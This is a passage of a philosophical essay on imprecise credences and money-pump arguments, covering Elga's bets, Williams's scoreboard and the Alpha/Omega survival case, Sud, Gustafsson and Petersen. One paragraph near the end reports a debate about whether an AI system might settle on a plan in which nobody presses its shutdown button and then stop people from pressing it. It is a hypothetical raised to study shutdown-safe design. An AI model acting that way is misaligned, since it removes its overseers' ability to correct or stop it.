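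One way to prevent this is to follow the *midpoint rule*, which treats a range of 10 to 80 per cent as if it were 45 per cent. Bet A is then worth $3.75 and Bet B $1.25, so you accept both. Elga objects that this leaves no reason for having a range. The rule requires you to pay up to $45, and no more, for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Anyone who thinks that seeing a jellyfish and two tubes of toothpaste can't determine an exact probability should find it just as odd that it determines an exact price. Lennertz's worry about always acting on a single credence also applies to this rule.

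*Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with finding another fault in the midpoint rule. The original article wrongly claimed that people who follow the rule bet as if they had precise credences. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win a race, and your credence that any given horse will win runs from 0 to 100 per cent. The midpoint is 50 per cent for each horse. Each horse has a ticket that costs 45 cents and pays a dollar if that horse wins. If you price the tickets one at a time, the rule requires you to buy all three, so you spend $1.35 to collect a dollar. Caprice, by contrast, permitted Alpha to avoid a certain loss.

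Elga also considers rules that connect the two decisions, by changing your credences when you act (Narrow), by holding you to a plan (Plan), or by judging the pair of choices as a whole (Sequence). He rejects these too and concludes that rational credences are precise. His argument allows people with the same evidence to have different credences, so two people could look at the same bag and reasonably arrive at 30 and 60 per cent.

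### Which rules allow you to reject both bets?

The 2010 article lists seven theories of choice as too permissive, including most of the well-known ones, but part of the list is wrong. The theories come from Isaac Levi, Peter Walley, I. J. Good, Teddy Seidenfeld, Marco Wolfenson and Terrence Fine, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin recommend the act with the best worst case, meaning the one whose lowest expected value across your credences is highest. If you consider each bet on its own, this rule requires you to reject both, rather than merely permitting it. If your credences range from 10 to 80 per cent, Bet A's worst case is −$5 and Bet B's is −$7.50, while refusing either bet costs nothing.

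The result changes if you know that you will follow the same rule when Bet B arrives, as Mahtani (2016) shows step by step in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. If you have already accepted Bet A, adding Bet B guarantees you $5, while refusing it has a worst case of −$5, so you will accept. If you have rejected Bet A, Bet B has a worst case of −$7.50, while refusing it leaves you at zero, so you will refuse. Accepting Bet A therefore leads to a certain $5 and rejecting it leads to nothing, so you accept Bet A.

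After long correspondence with Seidenfeld and a paper by Sahlin and Paul Weirich, Elga accepts this point in his errata and withdraws his claim about Gärdenfors and Sahlin. The correction mentions only their entry, but it should also apply to Gilboa and Schmeidler, who also base choice on the lowest expected utility. Elga had already warned in the original article that some versions of Seidenfeld's theory require you to accept at least one bet.

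Levi's rule is harder to classify because its second test depends on the agent's values. If that test is the worst-case one, under which Alpha would reject every investment, someone who can foresee their own choices will accept both bets, by the reasoning just given. If the second test rules out neither option given their values, they may reject both. Levi knew and accepted this. He thought that a person with indeterminate opinions need not act on the same probabilities in two different decisions, and that requiring them to do so would make people's judgments too rigid over time.

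The errata don't affect the remaining entries, and they don't help Caprice, which consists of Levi's first test alone. They also mention a drawback of the worst-case rule, which sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

### The same bets on survival

To put Alpha in the same position, let H be the claim that he survives, and suppose the broker offers him two contracts. In the *investment*, Alpha pays 10 now and Omega receives 25. In the *loan*, Alpha receives 15 now and Omega pays 25. If one util is worth one dollar and we count only what the offers affect, the results are as follows.

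| Alpha's choices | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| Investment only | +15 | −10 |
| Loan only | −10 | +15 |
| Accept both | +5 | +5 |

The investment is Bet B and the loan is Bet A. Alpha may refuse the investment because he might not be Omega, and then refuse the loan because he might be Omega. He has then turned down 5 utils he could have had on either sharpening.

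Foresight doesn't help Alpha here, just as it didn't with the buyback. Suppose he expects to take the loan half the time, whether or not he invests. On the survival sharpening, accepting the investment is worth (5 + 15)/2 = 10 and refusing it is worth (−10 + 0)/2 = −5, so accepting is better by 15. On the other sharpening, accepting is worth −2.5 and refusing is worth 7.5, so accepting is worse by 10. These differences are the same as for the investment on its own, because on either sharpening the loan changes Alpha's position by the same amount whether or not he has invested.

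Elga's problem carries over to survival, and the buyback closely resembles it, though not exactly. In both, a permissive rule applies to each choice separately, so the agent can act on a different sharpening or credence each time.

### Losses, forgone gains and missing facts

The buyback leaves Alpha with less than if he had never met the broker, which is a sure loss in the everyday sense. If he instead refuses the investment and the loan, he has exactly what he started with, and his only loss is a *forgone sure gain*. The difference matters for exploitation because the broker makes money from the buyback but not from the refusals.

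The contrast depends on where Alpha starts, though. Suppose he has already signed both the investment and the loan, so that he is 5 utils ahead on either sharpening, and the broker offers to cancel each contract for free. Giving up the investment loses him 15 utils if he is Omega and gains him 10 if he isn't. Giving up the loan gains him 10 if he is Omega and loses him 15 if he isn't. Caprice permits him to give up both, which saves the broker the 5 utils. The options and payoffs are the same as before, but now Alpha makes a loss by trading. Anyone who excuses the double refusal has to explain why it matters whether he held the contracts at the start.

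The difference between ignorance and indeterminacy is more serious. Elga advises the person with the toothpaste to adopt a precise credence. Any reasonable number will do, and the person can judge the guess by the next object out of the bag. If Alpha followed the same advice, a credence of 1 or 0 would commit him to one of the fixed policies that Williams rejects, while a credence in between would seem to need support from either epistemicism or degrees of truth.

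So an argument from sure loss to precise credences is less neutral here than it looks. Epistemicists and degree theorists can welcome it. But someone who rejects both accounts of vagueness would be giving up their view of what indeterminacy is to avoid losing 5 utils to a broker, when being more careful about the second contract might be enough.

Elga's complaint about the midpoint rule also changes, because it relied on the evidence being too thin to support an exact price. Alpha's evidence isn't thin, since he may know where every particle in Omega's body will end up. If he is Omega on exactly half of the sharpenings, then the figure 0.5 has some basis, but he lacks a reason to treat a share of sharpenings as betting odds. Also, none of his sharpenings gives him a credence of 0.5 in surviving, whereas the midpoint of 45 per cent is one of the credences in the range from 10 to 80.

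That last difference comes from Williams's refusal to fill in the gap between 0 and 1, which he notes is partly responsible for the later difficulties of his theory. The investment and the loan show one effect of this when they are combined into a single choice with four options. If p is the weight on survival, the investment alone is worth 25p − 10, the loan alone is worth 15 − 25p, and accepting both is worth 5. Accepting both is best when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, so someone whose range runs from 0.1 to 0.8 may take the guaranteed 5 under Caprice. Alpha may not, because his only weights are 0 and 1, and on each of them he does better with just one of the offers.

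The ban on compromise applies here too, with an odd result. If Alpha decides about both offers at once, Caprice forbids him to accept both, even though the certain $5 from doing so may be what makes Elga's premise compelling. Caprice also forbids him to reject both, so he can satisfy the premise only by gambling on one sharpening. If he decides about the offers one at a time, Caprice allows him to end up with both or with neither.

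The gap makes no difference to the buyback. None of its three courses of action is a compromise that an intermediate weight could favor, and by changing the prize, the broker can also exploit an Alpha whose range has no gap.

### Contesting the premise

Several philosophers have replied to Elga, some by doubting that rational agents must accept a bet and others by denying that only precise credences ensure that they do. Chandler makes both replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*.

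The objection to the premise is that it lacks support. Elga admits to having no argument for it beyond asking readers to imagine someone turning down both bets and agree that something has gone wrong. Chandler thinks this is too little reason to reject a whole theory of belief. Adding one more condition to the premise gives a slightly weaker principle that at least one well-known rule for imprecise credences satisfies, and we have no reason to insist on the stronger one. The most permissive rules violate even the weaker principle.

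With survival in place of H, the premise becomes that a rational Alpha will not invest and then cancel. Williams takes it as uncontroversial that this course is impermissible, and the case for agreeing with him is fairly strong, because the loss doesn't depend on who Omega is. Levi's worry about rigidity gives some reason to disagree. Someone who must stay faithful to an earlier opinion about the weather can hope that a new forecast will release them. Alpha expects nothing like a new forecast, so if his first choice binds him, it may bind him for good. But this also means he can't say that he cancelled because he learned something. Moss, who defends some agents that reject both bets, says that they may simply have changed their minds.

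Chandler also objects that Elga's proof shows at most that one rule, Caprice (also called *E-admissibility*), allows you to reject both bets. Even for Caprice, the proof has a gap, because what you gain from Bet A depends on what you will later do about Bet B.

The sums for Alpha's investment and loan suggest how to close the gap. If you expect to accept Bet B with the same probability whatever you do about Bet A, that expectation adds the same amount to the value of accepting Bet A as to the value of rejecting it, so at 80 per cent you may still reject Bet A. But the gap is real for other people. Suppose you are sure that you will accept Bet B if you have accepted Bet A and refuse it if you haven't. Then accepting Bet A is worth $5 and rejecting it is worth nothing on every credence you have, so even Caprice requires you to accept. Whether a permissive rule leads you to a certain loss therefore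 depends partly on what you expect to do later.

Alpha can't use this way out while he follows Randomize afresh at each fork, because he knows his chance of cancelling is 50 per cent. Looser rules than Caprice don't help either. Chandler describes two. Under *maximality*, an act is permissible unless some single alternative is better on every credence. With two options at each fork, this gives Alpha the same freedom as Caprice. Under *interval dominance*, an act is permissible if its best case is at least as good as the worst case of every alternative. Interval dominance would let Alpha buy the useless brochure and reject the contract even if he chose the whole course at once, since the best case for that course is +5 and no alternative has a worst case above −90.

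### Foreseeing a choice that is not yet settled

The worst-case rule works for Alpha, so the reply that defeated part of Elga's list succeeds on the survival case too. Mahtani reports that Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele also make this reply, though it isn't their ultimate objection to the argument. Suppose that Alpha always picks the act with the best worst case and knows that he does. He can see that he would accept the buyback, because its worst case is −95 and the worst case of keeping the contract is −100. Investing would therefore lead to +5 or −95, so he rejects the contract at the start. When the offers are the investment and the loan, he knows that he would take the loan after investing, to lock in the 5 utils, and refuse it otherwise, so he accepts both offers.

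Alpha also avoids the certain loss here if he follows Elga's other strict rule, the midpoint. The same is true if he chooses the option with the best *best* case, in which case he invests and keeps the contract.

| Alpha's rule | Contract and buyback | Investment and loan |
|---|---|---|
| Caprice at each fork | May invest and cancel | May refuse both |
| Randomize at each fork, half the sharpenings | Invests and cancels 25% of the time | Refuses both 25% of the time |
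| Best worst case, without foresight | Rejects the contract | Must refuse both |
| Best worst case, with foresight | Rejects the contract | Accepts both |
| A single weight on survival | Never invests and cancels | Never refuses both |

The worst-case rule can make people pay to avoid information, but this drawback disappears if Alpha already knows all the physical facts, because there is then no information about whether he is Omega for him to avoid. The rule still makes him turn down every investment offered on its own, however rich it would make Omega. It also makes him choose the same way on every trial, so it doesn't help someone who wants to make sense of inconstant choices.

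Mahtani turns that last point into a general objection. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if it rains in London at noon on some distant New Year's Day. You would buy it for a cent and refuse it at 99 cents. At 45 cents you waver, and whatever you do, you could easily have done the opposite with the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani argues that this instability is typical of the cases that lead people to believe in imprecise credences. Similarly, if you glimpse a jar of sweets and have to say whether it holds at least 150, you can answer, but neither you nor anyone watching could have predicted your answer.

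If that is right, the reply from foresight fails. It assumes that you know, when you are offered Bet A, exactly what you will do about Bet B, and people with imprecise credences usually don't know that. A defender of imprecise credences then has to find a rule that leaves betting unstable in ordinary cases but still makes it irrational to reject both bets. Permissive rules leave betting unstable but allow you to reject both. The midpoint and worst-case rules make it irrational to reject both, but only by making people's choices predictable.

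For the survival case, this objection is stronger than it needs to be. Randomize gives Alpha exact odds for his own future choices, which is more self-knowledge than Mahtani thinks most people have, and he can still invest on the basis of 52.5 against 10. But he has no settled choice to foresee. The evidence for instability is weaker in his case, because we have all wavered over something like a bet on the weather, but nobody has been in the Cabinet. An Alpha who calmly decided to side with survival every time would show no instability and would break no rule except Randomize.

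Mahtani also objects to Elga's conclusion that rational people have precise credences. If precise credences are compatible with wavering over the 45-cent ticket, having them doesn't explain why it is irrational to reject both bets. If they aren't, nearly everyone is irrational in the plain sense in which it is stupid to turn down a free $5, because that is the sense in which rejecting both bets seemed obviously irrational. Calling Alpha irrational in this sense would be even harsher, because Alpha has no evidence left to weigh, whereas someone who wavers about the rain may be failing to weigh the evidence properly.

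Mahtani thinks only Plan and Sequence could meet both demands, since each leaves people free to waver over isolated bets and restrains them only when their choices belong together. Both still face Elga's objection that, for someone who cares only about money, having rejected Bet A is no reason to treat Bet B differently.

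## Can earlier choices bind later ones?

Alpha loses 5 utils when he invests on one sharpening and cancels on another. A rule that tied his second choice to his first could prevent this loss while leaving his first choice free. Elga considers three such rules for people with imprecise credences. Under all three, it is irrational for them to reject both Bet A and Bet B, but they may reject Bet B if it is the only bet offered.

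### Narrow, Plan and Sequence

Under *Narrow*, acting changes your opinions, because you drop every probability function on which the act was not permissible. Suppose your credence in H runs from 10 to 80 per cent and you reject Bet A. You then drop every credence below 60 per cent, because Bet A was worth taking at those credences. Bet B is worth taking at every credence that remains, so you will accept it.

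Elga objects that Narrow changes your opinion without any new evidence. Suppose your credence in rain is so imprecise that you may wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that isn't waterproof. Under Narrow, putting on the poncho makes you confident that it will rain, and putting on the jacket makes you confident that it won't. But your clothes don't affect the weather, and you have no special talent for sensing rain, so learning what you are wearing gives you no evidence about whether it will rain.

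Under *Plan*, when you reject Bet A, you also form a plan to accept Bet B, and you carry it out unless something unforeseen happens. Your opinions don't change. Elga's counterexample is Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence that it will rain. In one situation, she is offered Bet B after rejecting Bet A, and in another, Bet B is the only bet she is ever offered. *Plan* requires her to accept Bet B in the first situation but allows her to refuse it in the second. Yet accepting has the same monetary consequences in both situations, as does refusing, and her beliefs about the rain are the same. Elga concludes that what is rationally required of her can't differ between the two situations, because the choices are alike in every respect she cares about.

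One might reply that refusing Bet B in the first situation would break Sally's plan. Elga answers that if breaking plans makes her feel guilty, she doesn't care only about money, which changes the case. If she doesn't mind breaking them, he says, a rule against it is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. Defenders of *resolute choice*, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, think instead that rationality sometimes requires you to follow a plan even when this doesn't serve your desires at the time. They cite cases in which people who keep their plans satisfy their desires better than people who don't.

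*Sequence*, which Elga adapts from proposals by Caspar Hare and Brian Weatherson, does not depend on a plan. It permits you to reject either bet, but not one after the other. Refusing Bet B is a permissible act in both of Sally's situations. But a perfectly rational person must avoid irrational sequences as well as irrational acts, and refusing Bet B completes an irrational sequence only if Sally has already rejected Bet A. *Sequence* therefore still treats her two situations differently.

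(The published article swaps Sally's situations when it states what Plan and Sequence imply. Elga's errata correct the passage on Sequence but not the one on Plan.)

### From hyperplans to a scoreboard

Williams begins with something like Sequence, following Weatherson in applying Caprice to whole courses of action. Investing and then cancelling is not the best course on any sharpening, so it is impermissible.

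Randomize needs a similar change. If Alpha is Omega on half of the sharpenings, he could pick one sharpening at random at the start and follow it throughout. He would have a 50 per cent chance of picking a sharpening that favours investing and a 50 per cent chance of picking one that favours cancelling, but he would never both invest and cancel.

The drawback is that the theory no longer guides single choices. Alpha doesn't know what offers lie ahead, so he would have to choose a *hyperplan*, a plan for what to do in every situation that might arise. No real person can do this. Williams says that advising someone to pick a hyperplan is as useless as advising them to throw a dart twenty metres and hit the bullseye. An ideal adviser who had worked out all the hyperplans couldn't just tell Alpha to invest, because investing is part of both a good plan and a terrible one.

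Michael Caie suggested to Williams that an easier way to keep track of a hyperplan is to adopt the beliefs and utilities that would justify it. Alpha could live as someone certain that he will survive. But he would then have given up his set-valued state of mind. Williams also notes that one motive for imprecise credences was the thought that real people can't keep track of precise ones.

Williams instead lets Alpha commit himself gradually. A *scoreboard* records which sharpenings are still live, and at first it contains all of them. When Alpha does something permissible on only some sharpenings, he strikes out the rest. After that, an act is "dynamically permissible" only if it is best on a sharpening that is still live. Williams takes the idea from Stewart Shapiro's work on vague language, which draws on David Lewis's.

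With a scoreboard, Alpha can avoid investing and then cancelling when he is offered the buyback. At the start he may invest or reject, because he is Omega on some live sharpenings and not on others. Investing is best only on the sharpenings where he is Omega, so if he invests, he rules out the others. Keeping the contract is better than cancelling on every remaining sharpening, so he must keep it when the broker comes back. If Alpha is Omega on half of the sharpenings, the scoreboard reduces his chance of investing and then cancelling from 25 per cent to zero.

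The same reasoning covers longer series of choices. If every act Alpha performs is best on some live sharpening, then at the end there is at least one sharpening on which all his acts were best. No other course does better on that sharpening, so his course can't be a sure loss. This assumes that he judges what is best on a sharpening by supposing that he will keep following it. That assumption causes difficulty when someone pays him to postpone his choice.

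Williams also shows that the scoreboard preserves the chances that Randomize assigns to whole courses of action. Suppose an agent decides first whether to do A and then whether to do B. No sharpening recommends doing both, because that is a sure loss. A 0.3 share of the sharpenings recommends doing only A, a 0.2 share recommends doing only B, and a 0.5 share recommends doing neither.

The agent therefore has a 0.3 chance of doing A. If they do A, the only live sharpenings are those that recommend A alone, so they will certainly not do B. If they don't do A, the live sharpenings make up 0.7 of the original total, and the agent has a 0.2/0.7, or 2/7, chance of doing B.

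| Course | Share of sharpenings | Chance with a scoreboard | Chance if the choices are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| A only | 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |

The scoreboard reproduces the original shares exactly, while independent choices lead to the sure loss 6 per cent of the time. The overall chance of doing B is also unchanged, at 0.2. (Williams's article puts it at 0.5, but that is a slip, since the figures in the example add up to 0.2.) This is an instance of the law of total probability:

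Ch(B) = Ch(A) × Ch(B | A) + Ch(not-A) × Ch(B | not-A)

where Ch(B | A) is the chance of doing B given that the agent has done A.

### What else the scoreboard forbids

The scoreboard rules out more than sure losses. The investment and the loan together guarantee Alpha 5 utils, but he can no longer accept both. If he accepts the investment, he strikes out the sharpenings on which he is not Omega, and must then refuse the loan. If he refuses the investment, he must accept the loan, so he can no longer refuse both either. Caprice already forbade accepting both when he chose everything at once, and the scoreboard extends the ban to choices he makes one at a time.

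This can give small choices large consequences. Suppose that on Monday Alpha can give up 1 util for Omega to receive 2, and on Tuesday he gets the broker's original offer. If he gives up the util on Monday, he must invest on Tuesday. Giving it up and then rejecting the broker's offer would leave him at +11 or −91. This is not a sure loss, because no other course does better on both sharpenings. The scoreboard rules it out only because it isn't the best course on either. If Alpha is Omega on just 5 per cent of the sharpenings, he has a 5 per cent chance of giving up the util on Monday. If he does, he is certain to invest on Tuesday.

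It is also unclear how long the record should last. Williams refers to a period during which the score evolves but doesn't say when the period ends. If Alpha starts a new scoreboard whenever the broker leaves the room, the broker can exploit him by leaving and returning. If he never starts a new one, a trivial choice could settle all his later decisions about Omega.

### The colour-patch test

Williams tests the scoreboard on a puzzle about vague words called the forced-march sorites. A speaker goes along a row of colour patches that runs from clear red to clear orange, and must say whether each one is red. Neighbouring patches look the same, so after calling one red she feels strong pressure to call the next one red too, even if she would probably have called it not-red had she seen it first. Yet she has to switch somewhere, and she seems to have no good reason to switch at any particular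 patch.

Suppose there are 99 borderline patches, so there are 100 places to draw the line. Patch 1 is red on 99 of these 100 cutoffs, so a speaker who follows Randomize has a 99/100 chance of calling it red. If she does, she rules out the one cutoff on which it isn't red. Patch 2 is red on 98 of the remaining 99, so her chance of calling it red is 98/99. As long as she keeps calling patches red, the chances for the next ones are 97/98, 96/97 and so on.

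If she has called every patch so far red, her chance of calling the next one red stays high for a surprisingly long time. After calling the first 90 patches red, she has a 9/10 chance of calling patch 91 red as well, although it is distinctly orange. For the last three patches, the chances are 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. If she saw patch 91 first, she would have only a 9 per cent chance of calling it red. This is consistent with the 9/10 figure because she has only a 10 per cent chance of calling all of the first 90 patches red. If she starts from the orange end, the pattern reverses, and she has a 3/4 chance of calling patch 3 not-red if she gets that far without switching.

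The model therefore explains the pressure to repeat one's last answer, though Williams designed it for other problems. It also implies that the speaker is equally likely to switch at any point, but only because the example gives every cutoff the same weight.

Some of what people do fits less well. Williams acknowledges that the chances near the end may be too high. A more serious problem is a pattern he cites from Diana Raffman's work. When a speaker finally calls a patch not-red and you ask her again about the last few patches, she now calls those not-red too. A speaker who kept a scoreboard couldn't do this, because she would already have struck out every cutoff on which those patches are not red.

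Williams replies that the model is only a baseline, which one could elaborate. But the pattern matters for Alpha, because it suggests that people sometimes keep their judgments consistent by revising the old ones. A speaker loses nothing by taking back the word "red", but if Alpha took back an earlier judgment after investing, Alpha would accept the buyback and lose 5 utils. So the colour-patch evidence somewhat supports the idea that earlier choices influence later ones, but it doesn't show that people treat their earlier choices as binding.

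### Does Sally's case still apply?

The scoreboard works almost the same way as Narrow, since both strike out whatever would not have permitted the act just performed. Williams replies to Elga that the scoreboard is separate from Alpha's beliefs, so the act changes only the record and not his state of mind. Alpha can act as if he will survive without coming to believe it, just as someone can wear a poncho without becoming confident that it will rain.

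This answers the objection about evidence. It also fits DiGiovanni's argument in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) that we shouldn't make ad hoc changes to our beliefs just because a decision rule gives counterintuitive results.

But if Alpha's beliefs stay the same, he is in Sally's position. Suppose he has refused the investment and the broker now offers him the loan. The scoreboard requires him to accept it, but would permit him to refuse if the loan were the only offer he ever received, even though its payoffs are the same either way. Sarah Moss calls such rules Restrictive. Alpha can ask why an offer he turned down should matter now, when all he cares about is what happens to him.

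Williams answers that dynamic permissibility matters only as a practical way to ensure that the whole course of action is permissible. That takes him back to Sequence, and Elga's objection to it still has some force. Once Alpha has refused the investment, he can no longer get the guaranteed 5 utils. He can accept the loan, for −10 or +15, or refuse it and get nothing. Neither option is better on both sharpenings. Accepting the loan would make his whole course of action best on one sharpening, but it is unclear why someone in his position should care about that.

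Sally's case therefore remains a good objection to treating the scoreboard as a requirement of rationality, but it is a weaker objection to using the scoreboard as a policy. Accepting the loan would be permissible even if Alpha had never received the other offer, so the policy doesn't require him to do anything that Caprice would forbid on its own. If Alpha keeps to the policy, he will never invest and then cancel. Williams still has to explain why it would be irrational for Alpha to abandon the policy halfway through.

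He could instead adopt the mind-making view, on which acting gives Alpha a new, arbitrary belief about whether he survives. Alpha's beliefs would then differ between the two cases, so Sally's argument would not apply, but the objection to Narrow would again need an answer.

### Looking ahead instead of back

Elga's argument about Sally prevents past choices from constraining present ones, but it doesn't prevent you from taking future choices into account. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, uses this gap to defend imprecise credences. Sud calls a sequence of acts admissible if it is best on at least one credence in your range. Under the *Forward Looking* rule, a permissible act must meet two conditions:

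- It is the start of an admissible sequence, counting only choices from now on.
- It is not "sequence-dominated". An act is sequence-dominated if later permissible choices could turn it into an inadmissible sequence, while some alternative act carries no such risk.

Suppose your credence in H again runs from 10 to 80 per cent, and you know you will be free to accept or reject Bet B whatever you do about Bet A. If you accept Bet A, you will end up with both bets or with Bet A alone, and both results are admissible. If you reject Bet A, you might end up with neither bet, which is inadmissible. The rule therefore requires you to accept Bet A. It also treats Sally's two situations alike, because her past does not affect what she may do about Bet B.

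The rule works without assuming that you will refuse Bet B after rejecting Bet A but accept it after accepting Bet A. If you would accept Bet B in either case, both first choices lead to admissible sequences. If you would refuse it in either case, only accepting Bet A does. So accepting Bet A is at least as safe on either prediction.

But "safe" here means only that you will avoid an inadmissible sequence. Accepting Bet A and then refusing Bet B loses you $10 if H is true, whereas rejecting both would have cost you nothing. Sud also notes that the rule may be too harsh on people who are certain they will accept Bet B, since they were never going to reject both. The order of the bets also matters, because the rule makes you accept whichever of the two comes first.

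Sud proves that the rule works for any finite series of two-way choices between bets on a single claim, at least for someone who cares only about money and knows which choices are coming. The rule fails when a choice has more than two options. In Sud's harder puzzle, a game-show contestant, Michael, picks one of Doors 1 to 3 and then one of Doors 4 to 6. The prizes depend on a claim q, and his credence in q ranges from 0 to 100 per cent. The table gives his total winnings in dollars, first if q is true and then if it is false.

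| | Door 4 (+4 / −4) | Door 5 (−4 / +4) | Door 6 (+2 / +2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 (9 / 5) | 13 / 1 | 5 / 9 | 11 / 7 |
| Door 2 (5 / 10) | 9 / 6 | 1 / 14 | 7 / 12 |
| Door 3 (8 / 7) | 12 / 3 | 4 / 11 | 10 / 9 |

Whichever door Michael opens first, he can end up with a pair of doors that pays less than another pair he could have chosen, whether or not q is true. Doors 1 and 5 pay less than Doors 2 and 6, as do Doors 3 and 5, and Doors 2 and 4 pay less than Doors 1 and 6. When Michael makes his second choice, each of the three doors is best on some credence in his range, so he may open any of them. He therefore can't protect himself by choosing carefully the first time. Sud concludes that Elga's argument succeeds when repaired in this way.

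Forward Looking helps Alpha even less, since he can still refuse both the investment and the loan. The rule works for someone whose credences range from 10 to 80 per cent because accepting both bets is best on some of those credences, but accepting both contracts isn't best on any of Alpha's. Accepting the investment could therefore lead him to an inadmissible sequence, just as refusing it could, so neither act is sequence-dominated. Sud's proof doesn't cover Alpha because it assumes that a person's credences fill an interval. One could repair the rule by making it guard only against sure losses. Alpha would then have to accept the investment.

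The scoreboard does keep Alpha from ending up with any of the bad combinations in the game show. Let q be the claim that Alpha is Omega. Opening Door 1 is best only if q is true, so if Alpha opens it, he rules out the sharpenings on which q is false and must then open Door 4. If he opens Door 2 first, he must then open Door 5. Either way, he has to give up the safe $10 or $9 from Doors 3 and 6.

### Which choice is the mistake?

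If we extend Forward Looking to the buyback, it implies that Alpha should not invest, because investing might lead him to cancel. Gustafsson (2022) reaches the same verdict from more general principles in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A *money pump* is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have kept for free. Gustafsson uses such cases to argue that rational preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options, you either prefer one or are indifferent between them.

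Suppose you can't compare an apple with an orange. You don't prefer either one, but you aren't indifferent, because making the apple slightly worse wouldn't lead you to prefer the orange. Gustafsson imagines two such options, A and B, where you can either keep A or move on to a second choice between B and a slightly worse version of A. The buyback has the same structure: A is rejecting the contract, B is investing and keeping the contract, and the worse version of A is investing and then cancelling.

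Gustafsson argues that if the whole sequence is irrational, at least one of the choices must be irrational too, provided there is nothing wrong with your beliefs and preferences. We choose at particular moments, so a ban on a sequence can't guide us unless it rules out a choice at one of those moments. This is an objection to Sequence. Gustafsson then argues that the second choice can't be the irrational one. By then A is no longer available, and letting it affect your decision would be like considering a sunk cost.

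That leaves the first choice. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what you actually go on to do, so moving on from A is irrational even if you then choose B. (Gustafsson had earlier argued that moving on would be fine as long as you did choose B.)

For Alpha, this means that he must reject the contract whenever he knows that a buyback offer would follow, however much Omega stands to gain. This is hard to believe, because he could invest and then turn down the buyback, which would be best if he is Omega. He might be certain that he would do so. Gustafsson replies that the argument makes no assumptions about what you expect to do. If following your usual way of breaking ties made cancelling irrational, an option you gave up or a rule you adopted would be affecting the second choice. The argument therefore depends on much the same assumption as Sally's case, that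 only the options still available matter. Someone who rejects that assumption can let Alpha invest but require him to keep the contract.

Avoiding the first step doesn't always work, as Gustafsson recognises. Seamus Bradley suggested to Sud a case in which both first steps are risky, which is easy to adapt to Alpha. Before Alpha decides about the contract, the broker makes him attach a bonus of 1 util to either investing or rejecting. A bonus this small doesn't settle which option he should take. DiGiovanni calls this feature of indeterminate beliefs insensitivity to mild sweetening.

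| Course of action | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus on investing, then invest | +101 | −99 |
| Bonus on investing, then reject | +10 | −90 |
| Bonus on rejecting, then invest | +100 | −100 |
| Bonus on rejecting, then reject | +11 | −89 |

Without a scoreboard, wherever Alpha puts the bonus, he may then choose the other option and so lose 1 util for certain. With a scoreboard, he can avoid this risk by putting the bonus on investing. That choice is best only if he is Omega, so he must then invest.

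Another answer is that there need not be a mistake. Williams assumes that if each choice in a finite series is worth making, the whole series should be too, but he reports that Teddy Seidenfeld disputes this. Seidenfeld holds fixed a controversial principle for choosing under uncertainty and shows that it forces a rational person to take a worse course than another that is available. He also distinguishes sharply between making a series of choices and choosing a whole plan at once, so he need not accept that the two should lead to the same result. He once said that people who wouldn't bet either for or against a claim at odds of 1 to 2 may be rational, though he had heard that General George C. Marshall defined such people as cowards.

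Without trying to refute Seidenfeld, Williams says it is still useful to know which rules for single choices would lead to good sequences of choices, even if rationality doesn't require us to follow them. The scoreboard supports this modest claim well, but it would not convince Elga, who asked what rationality requires.

### Planning with incomplete preferences

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives formal results on how far planning can protect an agent, and it distinguishes two kinds of protection. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. Caprice already makes Alpha unexploitable by the broker's offers, since it never requires him to take the losing course. To be opportunistic, he also needs some link between his choices.

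Petersen's rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, links earlier choices to later ones by having the agent stick to a plan that was acceptable at the outset. It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rational preferences need be neither complete nor transitive. Petersen proves that, under certain conditions, an agent who follows the dynamic rule has both kinds of protection.

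This result concerns incomplete preferences, and Alpha's are not incomplete in quite the same way. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), also by Gustafsson, describes someone who compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law and doesn't want to rank either at least as high as the other. Their preferences could be interpreted as incomplete, or it could be indeterminate what they prefer. The second interpretation fits Alpha better because he has a complete ranking on every sharpening.

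We could still apply Petersen's approach by counting Alpha as preferring one course to another only if it is better on every sharpening. In the examples here, every course that isn't a sure loss would then be acceptable at the outset. Alpha could accept both the investment and the loan for a guaranteed 5 utils, or make Monday's small payment and still reject the contract on Tuesday, though the scoreboard forbids both courses. So he can protect himself from sure losses without giving up compromise, and anyone who wants to keep the ban on compromise needs a separate argument for it. But this approach still makes later choices depend on what was available earlier, so it doesn't satisfy Elga's demand that Sally's two situations be treated alike.

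In the discussion of Petersen's article, John Wentworth objected that an agent of this kind picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences. Petersen replied that this confuses what the agent chose with what it had to choose. If the agent were offered the same options again, it might choose differently, and a preference for its first choice couldn't explain that.

They were discussing whether incomplete preferences could help to design an AI system that doesn't interfere with its own shutdown button. Wentworth worried that the system might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop people from pressing it. Petersen agreed that having several permissible plans isn't enough to prevent this, but said that Elliott Thornley's proposal, which they were discussing, includes further requirements.

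The same disagreement applies to Alpha. Once he has invested and ruled out the other sharpenings, he makes the same choices as someone who is certain of surviving. The broker would have to wipe Alpha's memory, or make the offer to his duplicates, to discover that Alpha might just as easily have rejected the contract.

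## Should the agent take money to postpone the choice?

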